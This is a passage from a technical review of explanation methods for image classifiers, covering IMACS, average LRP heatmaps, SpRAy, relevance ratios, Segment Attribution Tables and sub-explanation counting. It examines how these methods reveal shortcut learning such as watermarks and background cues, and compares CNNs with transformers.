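The flower test set is too small for the balanced sample that IMACS is meant to draw. A balanced sample for "sunflower" requires 25 false positives and 25 false negatives, but model A, at 95.1% accuracy, mislabels only about 27 of the roughly 550 test images. If those 27 errors are spread evenly over the classes, only about 11 involve sunflowers, split equally between false positives and false negatives.

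Model B makes about 112 mistakes on the marked test set, so 25 of them could easily be false positives. But 25 false negatives seem unlikely. If the classes are about equally large, the test set contains around 110 sunflowers, and B would have to miss almost a quarter of them even though the watermark pushes it towards answering "sunflower".

Schoop and colleagues do not explain how they filled the sample. They may have used fewer images, accepted an unbalanced sample or added images from the training set. Or they may have counted mistakes over all classes together. Each mislabelled image is a false negative for its true class and a false positive for its predicted class. Counted this way, 27 mistakes could provide 25 false negatives and 25 false positives, but most of the images would be in both groups.

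The missing detail does not change the main watermark result. Model A scored the watermarks near zero, model B scored them very high, and no plausible mixture of images would reverse that. The detail does matter for the confusion matrix view, because if model A had only five or six false positives, the near absence of watermarks among them would not be informative.

### A trained model against an untrained one

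In the second experiment, Schoop and colleagues compared the baseline flower model with an untrained network. The untrained network's average attributions were almost zero in every cluster, and its histogram had a single column at zero. Its rows of thumbnails were in no recognisable order. The clusters still contained similar-looking segments because a third network had produced the embeddings.

This control is easy to pass because an untrained network with five classes typically gives each class a probability of about 0.2, whatever the picture. Hiding a segment then barely changes the score, so every Shapley value is close to zero. Any program that scores segments this way would get the same result, even if it could not tell two trained models apart.

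The check does rule out the possibility that the high scores in the flower clusters came from the images alone, for example because sharp edges always receive high attributions. In that case, the untrained network would have shown them too. A harder control would be a model trained with watermarks on half of the images in every class. This model would have been trained on the watermark at least as often as model B, but could not have learned anything about sunflowers from it. Comparing it with B would separate the effect of training on watermarked images from the effect of relying on the watermark to classify them.

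### Two land-use models on each other's images

The third experiment used real data without planted features. Schoop and colleagues took two public land-use classification datasets, EuroSAT and UC Merced, and kept the classes they shared: agricultural, forest, freeway, industrial, residential, river and vegetation. They trained one network on each dataset. Both networks were ResNet50V2 models pretrained on ImageNet.

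| Accuracy | On EuroSAT images | On UC Merced images |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT model | 93.3% | 38.7% |
| Merced model | 23.06% | 95.1% |

Each model did well on its own data and badly on the other's. The Merced model was not far above chance on European images, since guessing among seven equally common classes would give about 14% accuracy. This is a severe case of domain shift, a difference between a model's training and test images.

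Schoop and colleagues used IMACS on the class "residential" to look for the cause of the EuroSAT model's failure on UC Merced. In one cluster, segments of vegetation had high attributions for the EuroSAT model, and almost all of these segments came from false positives. The Merced model's important segments were spread over the other clusters, which showed angled rooflines, residential streets and small buildings next to patches of greenery. They conclude that the EuroSAT model treats greenery as an important feature of residential areas.

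That is more than the 38.7% accuracy could have shown. A confusion matrix might have shown part of it, since a model that mistakes trees for housing would probably label many forest or vegetation images "residential". The clusters also show where in the image the evidence lay. But the finding has several weaknesses as a diagnosis of why the model failed, including the separate samples.

The Merced model makes too few mistakes to fill a balanced sample. UC Merced has 21 classes with 100 images each, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Seven classes provide 700 images, or about 900 if "residential" combines three of the original ones. Even if Schoop and colleagues had used every image and not only the test set, the model, at 95.1% accuracy, would mislabel only about 34 to 44 of them across all classes. The EuroSAT model mislabels more than 60%, so its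 sample could contain many green images wrongly labelled "residential", while the Merced model's sample contained few or none. The greenery cluster may therefore reflect which images each model got wrong as well as how each model treats greenery. Schoop and colleagues do not report running both models on the same green segments, which would settle the question.

They also report no test of how the model's output changes when the vegetation is altered, apart from the blurring IMACS uses to compute Shapley values. Blurring removes fine texture but leaves the vegetation green, so if the EuroSAT model responded only to colour, blurring would change its output little and the segment would score low. The high scores suggest that the fine texture of leaves or grass mattered at least as much as colour. Replacing the vegetation with bare soil, or changing its colour while keeping its texture, would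 show what the model responds to.

### The difference in resolution

EuroSAT and UC Merced show different continents, and their images differ in sharpness. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, built their dataset from images the Sentinel-2A satellite took over cities in 34 European countries. UC Merced's creators, as described in Academic Torrents' *UC Merced Land Use Dataset*, cut theirs by hand from much sharper images of American urban areas. Helber and colleagues say those images were taken from an aircraft. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

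| | EuroSAT | UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| Width of one pixel on the ground | 10 m | 1 foot (about 0.3 m) |
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 256 × 256 |
| Width of the area in one image | 640 m | 78 m |
| A house 10 m wide | 1 pixel | about 33 pixels |
| Width of one IMACS grid cell | 160 m | about 20 m |

An image in EuroSAT covers about 67 times as much land as one in UC Merced, enough to show a whole neighbourhood rather than a few houses. The EuroSAT model cannot have learned to recognise angled rooflines, because an ordinary roof is a dot in its training images. We would therefore expect the contrast that IMACS displayed, rooflines for the UC Merced model and greenery for the EuroSAT model, from the difference in resolution alone, even if European and American suburbs looked the same.

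Resolution could also explain the greenery. At 10 metres per pixel, a forest is probably a fairly smooth patch of dark green, while a residential area is a busy mixture of roofs, roads and gardens. At 30 centimetres per pixel, trees also look busy, with separate crowns, gaps and shadows. A model that learned to associate busy texture with housing would mistake such trees for a residential area. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the Shapley scores, since blurring removes this texture. If it is right, the model picked up texture, and "greenery" is a misleading name for it.

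Helber and colleagues call datasets as sharp as UC Merced "difficult to compare" with EuroSAT. They mention that sharper images allow finer classes, such as churches and schools. They also left out atmospheric correction, which removes the air's effect on colours, so some EuroSAT images have a colour cast. Schoop and colleagues describe the experiment as a shift between European cities and regions of the United States and do not discuss resolution.

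Shrinking the UC Merced images to 10 metres per pixel would leave each one only 8 pixels wide, so it would not solve the problem. A fairer test would cut squares 640 metres wide from American aerial images and reduce them to 64 by 64 pixels. If the EuroSAT model did well on those, resolution would be the main cause of its failure. Otherwise, the cause would be the places, the colours or the class definitions.

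The class definitions are also uncertain. The class list on Hugging Face's *UC Merced* page has dense, medium and sparse residential areas, but no class called "residential". EuroSAT has one class for residential buildings. Schoop and colleagues must have merged, dropped or renamed classes to get their seven, but they do not say how. If they included the sparse residential images, many of the correct examples would be mostly trees and lawn, so greenery would be a fairly sensible clue. Otherwise, using it would look much more like an error.

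### No measured detection rate, and no later test

Schoop and colleagues call these experiments validation, but they report no user study, no repeated training runs and no numerical score for how well IMACS detects differences. A user study was fairly clearly needed, because users of IMACS have to name what a cluster shows. It could have tested whether people who had not been told about the watermark would notice it and draw the right conclusion.

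Without repeated training runs, we can't tell how large a difference IMACS would show between two models trained on the same data. Random variation is unlikely to explain the watermark result, because the watermark's attributions were near zero in one model and the highest of any cluster in the other. It could more easily explain smaller differences. Even the accuracies on the models' own test sets are hard to interpret. Model B scored about 3 points lower than model A, or about 17 images out of 550, although a shortcut normally helps on test images that share it. The models Clark and colleagues trained on a class-dependent watermark did slightly better on their own kind of test data than the models trained without one. Model B's lower accuracy may have come from the watermark or from an unlucky training run.

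A detection score would require tests on many planted features of different sizes and frequencies. Researchers could count how often the right cluster ranks first, and how often IMACS shows an equally large difference between two models that have no planted difference. Schoop and colleagues tested only one feature, planted in 50% of a single class. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) varied the share of training images that carried a similar watermark, but they used their own method, the Segment Attribution Table.

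Nobody else appears to have reused or tested IMACS since 2022, so the evidence for it still consists of the three experiments its developers ran. Hinns and Martens, whose method is probably the closest later one, do not cite it. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) does not cite it either. It also uses attributions and k-means to uncover shortcuts, but it clusters whole images for a single model. *Compress and Compare* (2024), a tool for comparing compressed versions of models, does not cite IMACS either.

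## How else can attributions be pooled across a dataset?

IMACS puts two pieces of an image in the same cluster when a third network gives them similar embeddings. Other methods need no embeddings and pool attributions by their position in the frame, by whether they fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object, or by the label of the image region they fall on, such as "eyes" or "watermark". Researchers have compared two classifiers in each of these ways, and a shortcut that one method misses is often easy to see with another.

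### Average heatmaps

The simplest way to pool by position is to average heatmaps pixel by pixel, as Bach and colleagues did for the Fisher vector model and the deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007. They used 47 to 177 images for each average and also looked at single images. The table gives each model's average precision and shows where most of its attribution fell.

| Class | Fisher vector model | Deep network | Fisher vector model's attribution | Deep network's attribution |
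|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | copyright tag | horse |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | water below the boat | boat |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | wool, some grass | outline of the sheep |
| Mean of 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, re-examined the same two models and found the tag on about a fifth of the horse images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. Researchers use the name for models that reach the right answer from the wrong evidence.) The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse in a photograph it had classified correctly once they removed the tag, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the picture as a horse. Over the whole test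 set, the Fisher vector model detected a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, while the tag made little difference to the deep network's results.

For images of boats, the Fisher vector model's average heatmap was brightest along the bottom of the frame, where the water usually is, while the deep network's was brightest in the middle. Boats low in the picture counted against "boat" in the Fisher vector model, apparently because they hid the water. That model classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the deep network.

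The finding about sheep is weaker because it rests on two photographs. The Fisher vector model relied on the texture of the wool, while the deep network relied on the animal's contour. An average heatmap could hardly have shown this difference, since wool and contour lie in almost the same place. The heatmap shows only positions, so the reader has to infer which feature the model used, and that is harder for two properties of the same object than for a tag in a corner.

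Bach and colleagues attribute the contrast to depth, saying that the Fisher vector model makes up for its shallow design by using context. That may be right, but the models' training data also differed. The Fisher vector model learned only from the VOC 2007 training images, while the deep network was first trained on ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied, and then on VOC 2012. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that ImageNet has classes for zebras and for sorrels, a kind of horse, so the network already had features for horses before it was trained on the PASCAL images. Bach and colleagues do not say how many of the 2012 horse images carry the tag, so the network may also have had fewer chances to learn it.

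The models' inputs also differed. The Fisher vector model used images up to 480 pixels on the longer side, while the deep network used crops of 227 by 227 pixels, where small print is harder to make out. The Fisher vector model also computes separate features for eight overlapping areas of the picture, which makes a mark that is always in the same corner especially easy to learn. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the design or the training data was responsible.

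The two models' heatmaps also came from different versions of LRP. The deep network's heatmaps used a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. The Fisher vector model's used the stabilised rule and spread each local feature's relevance evenly over the patch it came from, which blurs the map. These differences could account for some of the smaller differences between the heatmaps, but not for the relevance on the tag, because removing the tag changed the prediction.

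### SpRAy: clusters of whole heatmaps

An average blends together whatever a model does on different images. If a model relies on a tag in some photographs and on the horse in others, the average map shows a faint corner and a faint centre, and nobody can see that they belong to different pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to separate such groups. It has four steps:

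1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. In the PASCAL experiments this was 20 by 20 cells, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside and few links between them.
4. Use the eigengap, explained below, to find how many well-separated groups there are, and inspect them by eye.

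The links form a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmap $i$ is among the nearest neighbours of heatmap $j$ or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap, the graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

The graph Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so all but one of the zeros become small positive numbers, followed by a jump to larger eigenvalues called the eigengap.

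The eigenvalues of a similarity graph's Laplacian can suggest how many groups the heatmaps form, whereas with k-means, which IMACS uses, the user has to choose the number. For example, if four heatmaps form two similar pairs, with a link of weight 1 inside each pair and no link between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins one heatmap in the first pair to one in the second, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump is still after the second. When the groups overlap heavily, there is no clear jump.

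SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse images. In one group the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two it relied on a copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group, so clustering them without the heatmaps would not have revealed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag.

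Grouping the heatmaps exposed a flaw in the deep network, which had looked like the sound one of the two. In one distinct group of its "aeroplane" heatmaps, the attribution lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by copying the border pixels. When an aeroplane is in the sky, this produces smooth blue bands, and the network had learned to use them. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by filling the edges in other ways. Every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score, and random noise lowered it most. A manual inspection of heatmaps for all twenty classes had missed the problem.

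SpRAy works only if the heatmaps within a class vary. If a model relies on the same corner in every image of a class, its heatmaps form one group, just as they would if it always relied on the horse. An average heatmap would reveal the reliance on the corner, so it makes sense to look at both the average and SpRAy's groups.

SpRAy also analyses one model at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran it separately on the two classifiers and compared the eigenvalues and groups. They had no shared clusters on which to compute a mean attribution difference. However, each group is a list of images, so a user can look at model B's heatmaps for the images in model A's tag group.

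### Why a moving mark splits into several clusters

Before clustering, SpRAy turns each heatmap into a list of numbers, one per grid cell, and compares the lists cell by cell. Two heatmaps that are bright in different corners have no bright cells in common, even if the same watermark caused both. Hinns and Martens therefore expect SpRAy to return a separate cluster for each position of a moving watermark.

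A simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. Give every heatmap a total relevance of 1. In the first, all of it lies in the bottom-left cell, and in the second, all of it lies in the bottom-right cell. The distance between them is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. In a third heatmap, a horse in the middle spreads the relevance evenly over 100 cells, with 0.01 in each. Its distance from either of the first two is

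$$\sqrt{1^2 + 100 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.00$$

The two watermark maps are closer to the horse map than to each other. Watermark maps form a separate cluster for each corner if each corner has many of them. If there are only a few, their nearest neighbours include ordinary horse maps, and they may not form a cluster.

The PASCAL horse photographs are a mild example of how a mark's position affects clustering. All the tags were at the bottom of the frame, mostly on the left, but SpRAy still divided them by the photograph's orientation, probably because squeezing upright and wide pictures into the same square moves and stretches the tag differently. A person can easily recognise that two clusters show the same tag, but a mark that could be anywhere would not form clusters at all.

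A mark also fades from an average heatmap when its position varies between images. If a fifth of the images have the mark in the same corner, that corner is a fifth as bright in the average as in a marked image. If the mark is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, each corner is only a twentieth as bright.

One possible remedy is to cluster attributions from deeper layers, where features depend less on position. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tried this on a network trained on ImageNet. For "swimming trunks", the clusters were most distinct in an intermediate layer, and one consisted of bare male torsos. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", they were most distinct at the pixel level. No single layer was best for all classes, so a user would have to try several.

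### How reliably SpRAy finds shortcuts

ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many for anyone to study the eigenvalues of each, so Anders and colleagues used a separability score to decide which classes to inspect first. A class scores high when its clusters lie far apart compared with their own spread. The researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. High scores were a good guide to possible shortcuts, such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained possible shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgment of what counted as a possible shortcut was subjective.

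The most distinct cluster is not always the suspicious one, so someone who knows what the class should look like has to inspect the clusters. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the torsos came third out of 32.

Anders and colleagues also ran a test with a known shortcut. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in each they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and left everything else white. They trained a network on each version and coloured every digit in the validation set to see whether the network would be misled. They kept the attributions of the three colour channels separate because the colour and the digit occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap of positions alone would not show which of the two mattered.

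SpRAy gave high scores for six of the ten digits. For five of these, colouring the validation images lowered accuracy from about 98% to below 30%, so the network had clearly learned the shortcut. The sixth was the digit 1, where the colour did much less damage, which makes the high score hard to interpret. The score for the digit 8 was close to zero, even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. SpRAy therefore found most of the harmful shortcuts but missed this one, so a user cannot conclude from two models' low scores that neither has learned a shortcut.

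SpRAy appears to do worse under harder conditions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. Four require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. They ran these four once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, where a person inspects the clusters and labels a whole cluster at a time. They used small datasets in which the shortcut was almost always present in one class, as they think is common in medicine. They conclude that automated tools like SpRAy "struggle with complex features and severe imbalance", and that this limits the practical use of the correction methods. They know of no broadly suitable replacement except labelling the images by hand.

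One likely reason for the trouble with imbalance is the way heatmaps are linked. Suppose 98 of 100 images in a class carry a mark and two do not. Lapuschkin and colleagues link each heatmap to about $\log n$ neighbours, which is roughly five for 100 images. Each unmarked image has only one other image like it, so at least four of its five links go to marked images, and the two cannot form a separate group whatever their heatmaps look like.

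Labelling individual images requires more accurate clusters than comparing two models does. A cluster with a few wrong members can still show that model B relies on a watermark, but those errors would give a correction method wrong labels. The result is still a warning for model comparison, because people would particularly want to find a shortcut that covers nearly a whole class.

### Inside and outside the box

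Many datasets come with a bounding box around each object, which allows a pooling rule that does not depend on where in the frame the object stands. The outside-inside relevance ratio of Bach and colleagues divides the average relevance outside the box by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

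$P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box. The ratio depends heavily on the box's size. In both rows of the next table, 60% of the relevance lies outside the box.

| Share of the image inside the box | Average outside | Average inside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.60 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50 | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 | 2.25 |

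The relevance is divided in the same way in both cases, but the first ratio suggests a model that concentrates on the object and the second suggests one that concentrates on the background. Comparing these ratios between classes is therefore risky if their objects fill different amounts of the frame.

Comparing two models on the same image is safer, as long as the ratios are divided rather than subtracted. If model A puts 30% of its relevance outside the box and model B puts 60%, B's ratio is 3.5 times A's for any size of box. The difference between the ratios, however, is 0.36 for the small box in the table and 1.61 for the large one, so images with large objects would dominate an average of differences.

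Lapuschkin and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different quantity. They count only pixels with positive relevance, both in the sums and in the numbers of pixels by which they divide. Suppose that the box covers 25% of the image, that every pixel inside has positive relevance, and that the 60% outside lies entirely on a tag covering 3% of the image. The original ratio is 0.5. The later version divides by the area of the tag and gives

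$$\mu = \frac{0.60/0.03}{0.40/0.25} = 12.5$$

The later version is much more sensitive to a small, bright mark, but it depends on how widely each model's heatmap spreads as well as on how much of it falls outside.

On PASCAL, the Fisher vector model's ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky helped it. Both models had fairly high ratios for chairs, sofas and dining tables. These objects often appear in the same room, and a sofa beside a chair counts as background when the class is "chair".

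The ratio misses differences between the models that lie entirely inside or entirely outside the box. It was low for sheep under both models because wool and outline are both inside. The deep network's ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest, although the network was using the blue bands at the edges. Most of its relevance lay on the aeroplanes, and averaging hid the rest. The boxes are also crude. An aeroplane photographed during take-off lies diagonally in its box, so much of the sky counts as part of the object.

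### Regions with names

Pfau and colleagues introduced Global Saliency, an early method of pooling attributions by named region, in 2019. According to Hinns and Martens, it averages attributions over a single kind of region, which a specially trained segmentation model must first find. One use was to check whether a model that diagnoses skin lesions relies on doctors' ink marks on the skin.

Hinns and Martens point out that a Global Saliency of 15, for example, can't be interpreted alone, because the number depends on the attribution method, the dataset and the model. It becomes informative when compared with the value for a second version of the model, or when the ink scores higher than the lesion. This hardly matters to someone who already has two models to compare. A more serious limit is that Global Saliency measures only the region the user already suspects.

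Hinns and Martens extended the idea to many regions at once with their Segment Attribution Tables, or SATs. A segmentation model finds the named regions in each image, and the table has a row for each region with its mean attribution:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

$A(x,y)$ is the attribution of a pixel, $M_i(x,y)$ is 1 inside region $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the region. If the attribution method produces negative values, Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of the mean. A region with consistent evidence against the class then scores as high as one with equally consistent evidence for it. This is a drawback for comparing models, because a region with a mean of 0.01 under model A and −0.01 under model B shows no difference unless the sign is kept.

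Another method is to rank the regions in each image, with 1 for the highest mean attribution, and average the ranks over the dataset. Ranks do not change when a model's logits double, so they avoid the scale problem that affects raw attributions. But each region's rank depends on the other regions. If the watermark rises from last place to first, every other region drops one place, even if its own attribution has not changed.

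Not every region appears in every image, so there are two ways to average a region's attribution or rank. Relative averaging uses only the images in which the region was found. Absolute averaging uses all images and assigns the region an attribution of zero, or a rank below all the regions found, wherever it is missing. In one test on photographs of Chihuahuas, the nose and the tongue had almost the same relative rank, 2.92 and 2.93. The segmentation model found the nose in 96 of 100 photographs and the tongue in only 14, so the nose's absolute rank was 3.18 and the tongue's was 8.67.

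The choice between relative and absolute averaging can change which difference between two models ranks first. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 images, and its mean attribution in those 20 is 0.001 under model A and 0.010 under model B. The mane appears in all 100, with a mean of 0.006 under A and 0.003 under B. Relative averaging uses only the images that contain the region, so the watermark ranks first with a difference of 0.009, against −0.003 for the mane. Absolute averaging divides by all 100 images, which shrinks the watermark's difference to 0.0018 and puts the mane first. Relative averaging is better for finding rare shortcuts, but a region found in one or two images can then reach the top by accident, so the number of images should be printed beside the average, as Hinns and Martens do.

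Absolute averaging also makes rankings look more alike than they are. Hinns and Martens found that six attribution methods largely agreed on the Chihuahuas, but they warn that part of this agreement comes from the missing regions, which every method ranks last. The same would happen when comparing two models, since both use the same segmentation.

### A biased model and a less-biased one

Hinns and Martens used SATs to compare two networks on the Biased Action Recognition (BAR) dataset, which has six classes of human action. The training images show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls, diving underwater and fishing on the surface of water. The test images show the same actions elsewhere. The biased network learned from the training images alone. The less-biased one had the same architecture, but its training data also included some test images, and the researchers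 randomly cropped and flipped images during its training. The next table gives average ranks for selected regions, where a lower number means more influence.

| Class | Region | Biased network | Less-biased network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | person | 2.25 | 1.91 |
| Climbing | rock | 2.21 | 3.03 |
| Diving | person | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Diving | water | 2.51 | 3.49 |
| Fishing | person | 4.32 | 3.87 |
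| Fishing | sea | 3.34 | 3.76 |

As expected, the person ranks higher in the less-biased network than in the biased one for all three classes, and the typical settings mostly rank lower. But in the less-biased network, the person ranks first only for climbing. Its highest-ranked region for diving is "mountain", which ranked fourth in the biased network, so it may have replaced part of one background shortcut with another.

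The person's average rank improves only slightly, by 0.33 to 0.45 of a place, and this may not reflect any change in how the networks respond to people. If the rock's attribution drops below the person's in a third of the climbing images, the person's average rank improves by a third of a place even though the person's attribution is unchanged. Mean attributions would show whether the person's attribution had increased.

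The two networks' training also differs in two ways, the extra images and the cropping and flipping. Hinns and Martens give no accuracies for the two networks, so the reader cannot check how much less biased the second one was. The experiment shows that SATs respond plausibly to a change in training, but not how accurately they measure that change.

### The zebra series

In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens controlled the shortcut more closely. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and placed a text watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. The share of zebras with the watermark ranged from none to all across nine training sets. They computed SATs on test images with the watermark, using twelve named regions.

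| Zebra training images with a watermark | 0% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the watermark | 9.50 | 9.74 | 4.98 | 3.88 | 2.27 | 1.92 |
| Average rank of the eyes | 3.84 | 3.91 | 4.37 | 4.22 | 4.68 | 5.56 |

The watermark ranked last at 10%, second at 15%, and first from 20% on. The random corners, which would have caused difficulties for average heatmaps and SpRAy, did not matter here. The network trained without watermarks is a useful control because Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps can highlight a watermark even when the training images had none. In that network the watermark ranked eleventh out of twelve, so its later rise must be due to training.

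Ranks can be misleading, as the row for the eyes shows. Between 0% and 25%, the eyes drop by 0.84 of a place. The watermark's climb from near the bottom to the top could lower them by up to one place, so this drop isn't evidence that the network uses the eyes less. At 50% they have dropped by 1.72 places, more than the watermark's climb alone could cause.

Hinns and Martens compare these ranks with accuracy. When 25% of the zebra training images carried the watermark, the network's accuracy on the clean and the watermarked test images differed by only 3.6%. When all the zebra training images carried it, the difference was 50%, because the network called every unmarked animal a horse. They conclude that SATs reveal the shortcut well before accuracy does.

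The comparison is somewhat unfair to accuracy because the watermark could only help on the watermarked test set. The network that relied on the watermark alone classified every image in that set correctly, which is possible only if the horses had no watermark. Accuracy can therefore rise by at most the network's error rate on clean images, which is small for a network that already recognises most zebras. Horses with a watermark would have been a harder test, like the marked images of every class in the IMACS flower experiment. The zebra result does hold for someone who has only ordinary test images, as most people do.

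It is also unclear how precise the 15% threshold is. The series has only one network per proportion, and the jump from last place to second between 10% and 15% is so abrupt that retraining the networks might well shift the threshold.

### What the names leave out

The watermark appeared in the zebra tables because Hinns and Martens had put it on the list of regions. They gave the segmentation model DINO-X the names of twelve regions to find. For their earlier tests on ImageNet, they had edited a list of names proposed by ChatGPT. For the zebra series, they replaced the least important region, "neck", with "watermark". DINO-X found the watermark in 247 of 250 test images, but with the original list, the tables would have had no row for its attribution.

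SATs therefore work best for checking a list of suspected shortcuts, just as Global Saliency works best for checking one. The list can be long and include generic items such as "text", "border" and "sky". But some shortcuts are hard to outline even when they can be named. A segmentation model can find a logo, but probably not a colour cast or the sharpness of a photograph.

Segmentation adds its own errors. Hinns and Martens mention wrong labels, missed objects and regions of the wrong size, such as a whole animal where the user wanted its parts. They also widened every region by two pixels on each side, because attributions tend to gather at edges and the outlines were often too tight. This greatly enlarges a small region. A square of 6 by 6 pixels becomes one of 10 by 10, with nearly three times the area. Regions may also overlap, so the eyes can count once as "eyes" and again as part of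 "head".

When both models use the same images and outlines, these errors affect both tables. They can blur a difference between the models but are less likely to create one. This is an advantage over the original design of IMACS, in which each model has its own sample of segments.

An extra row for everything outside the named regions would make the method safer. If model B has much more attribution there than model A, the list is missing something. The user could then run SpRAy or IMACS on those images, name what they find, and add it to the list.

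## What do dataset-wide attributions show about different architectures and training methods?

The comparisons described so far mostly involve two models, but some researchers have run one explanation method over a whole dataset for a dozen or more networks. They compute a statistic for each image, such as the size of the smallest part a network needs to recognise it, and average it for each network. The averages differ between families of networks, but the families also differ in their training images and procedures, as the Fisher vector model and the deep network on PASCAL did. The differences in the averages are therefore not necessarily due to architecture.

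### Counting sufficient sets of patches

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) compared 13 networks of similar size and accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images. They divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations. Each is a set of patches that, with the rest of the image blurred, keeps the network's confidence in its answer at 90% or more of its value for the full image, but would not if any patch were removed. An image usually has several such sets. The search runs the network on many combinations of patches and does not use gradients.

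The next step, sub-explanation counting, tests whether a network stays confident when part of a sufficient set is missing. The program deletes patches from each set one at a time, as long as the confidence stays above half of its full-image value, and counts the smaller sets that meet this threshold. Suppose two networks both recognise a harvester with a confidence of 0.80, and both reach 0.74 from four patches. Without one of the four, the first network still reaches 0.60 and the second only 0.15. The threshold is 0.40, so the three remaining patches count as a sub-explanation only for the first network.

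In the first kind of behaviour, which Jiang and colleagues call compositional, confidence builds up from many patches and falls gradually when some are missing. They call a network disjunctive if any one of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident answer and losing a patch from a set lowers confidence sharply. Both kinds of network can handle a partly hidden object, the disjunctive kind by switching to another set.

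The table gives averages per image for some of the networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. A distilled transformer learned partly by imitating the outputs of another network, here a convolutional one.

| Network | Type | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Sub-explanations at 80% of full confidence | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.93 | 7.17 | 27 | 330 |
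| ResNet50 | older convolutional | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C1 | convolutional, newer training | 9.52 | 6.37 | 194 | 592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | distilled transformer | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |

At the 50% threshold, the four transformers trained without distillation had between 2,408 and 7,268 sub-explanations. The five ordinary convolutional networks had between 297 and 592, and the three distilled transformers had between 254 and 468. ConvNeXt-T was unusual because it had both many small sufficient sets, like the newer convolutional networks, and thousands of sub-explanations.

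The contrast depends on the threshold. At 80%, DeiT-S had fewer sub-explanations than ResNet50-C1, so it would not count as the more compositional of the two. The averages probably also hide large differences between images. A set of six patches has 62 smaller subsets, so 10.28 such sets would have about 640 in total, far fewer than ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360. Each extra patch doubles the number of subsets, so a minority of images with large sets may account for most of the total. Alternatively, the program may count the same subset more than once when different orders of deletion lead to it. Medians would be easier to interpret.

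### Normalization, distillation and data augmentation

Jiang and colleagues expected the difference to come from attention, which transformers use to combine information from distant patches. To test this, they changed the design of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T step by step and retrained them. They first reduced the receptive field, the area of the image that a unit can draw on. Then they replaced layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values across all channels, with batch normalization, which rescales each channel separately and is common in convolutional networks. They also tried group normalization, which rescales values within groups of channels. The table shows sub-explanations at the 50% threshold.

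| | Original | Smaller receptive field | Smaller field, group normalization | Smaller field, batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

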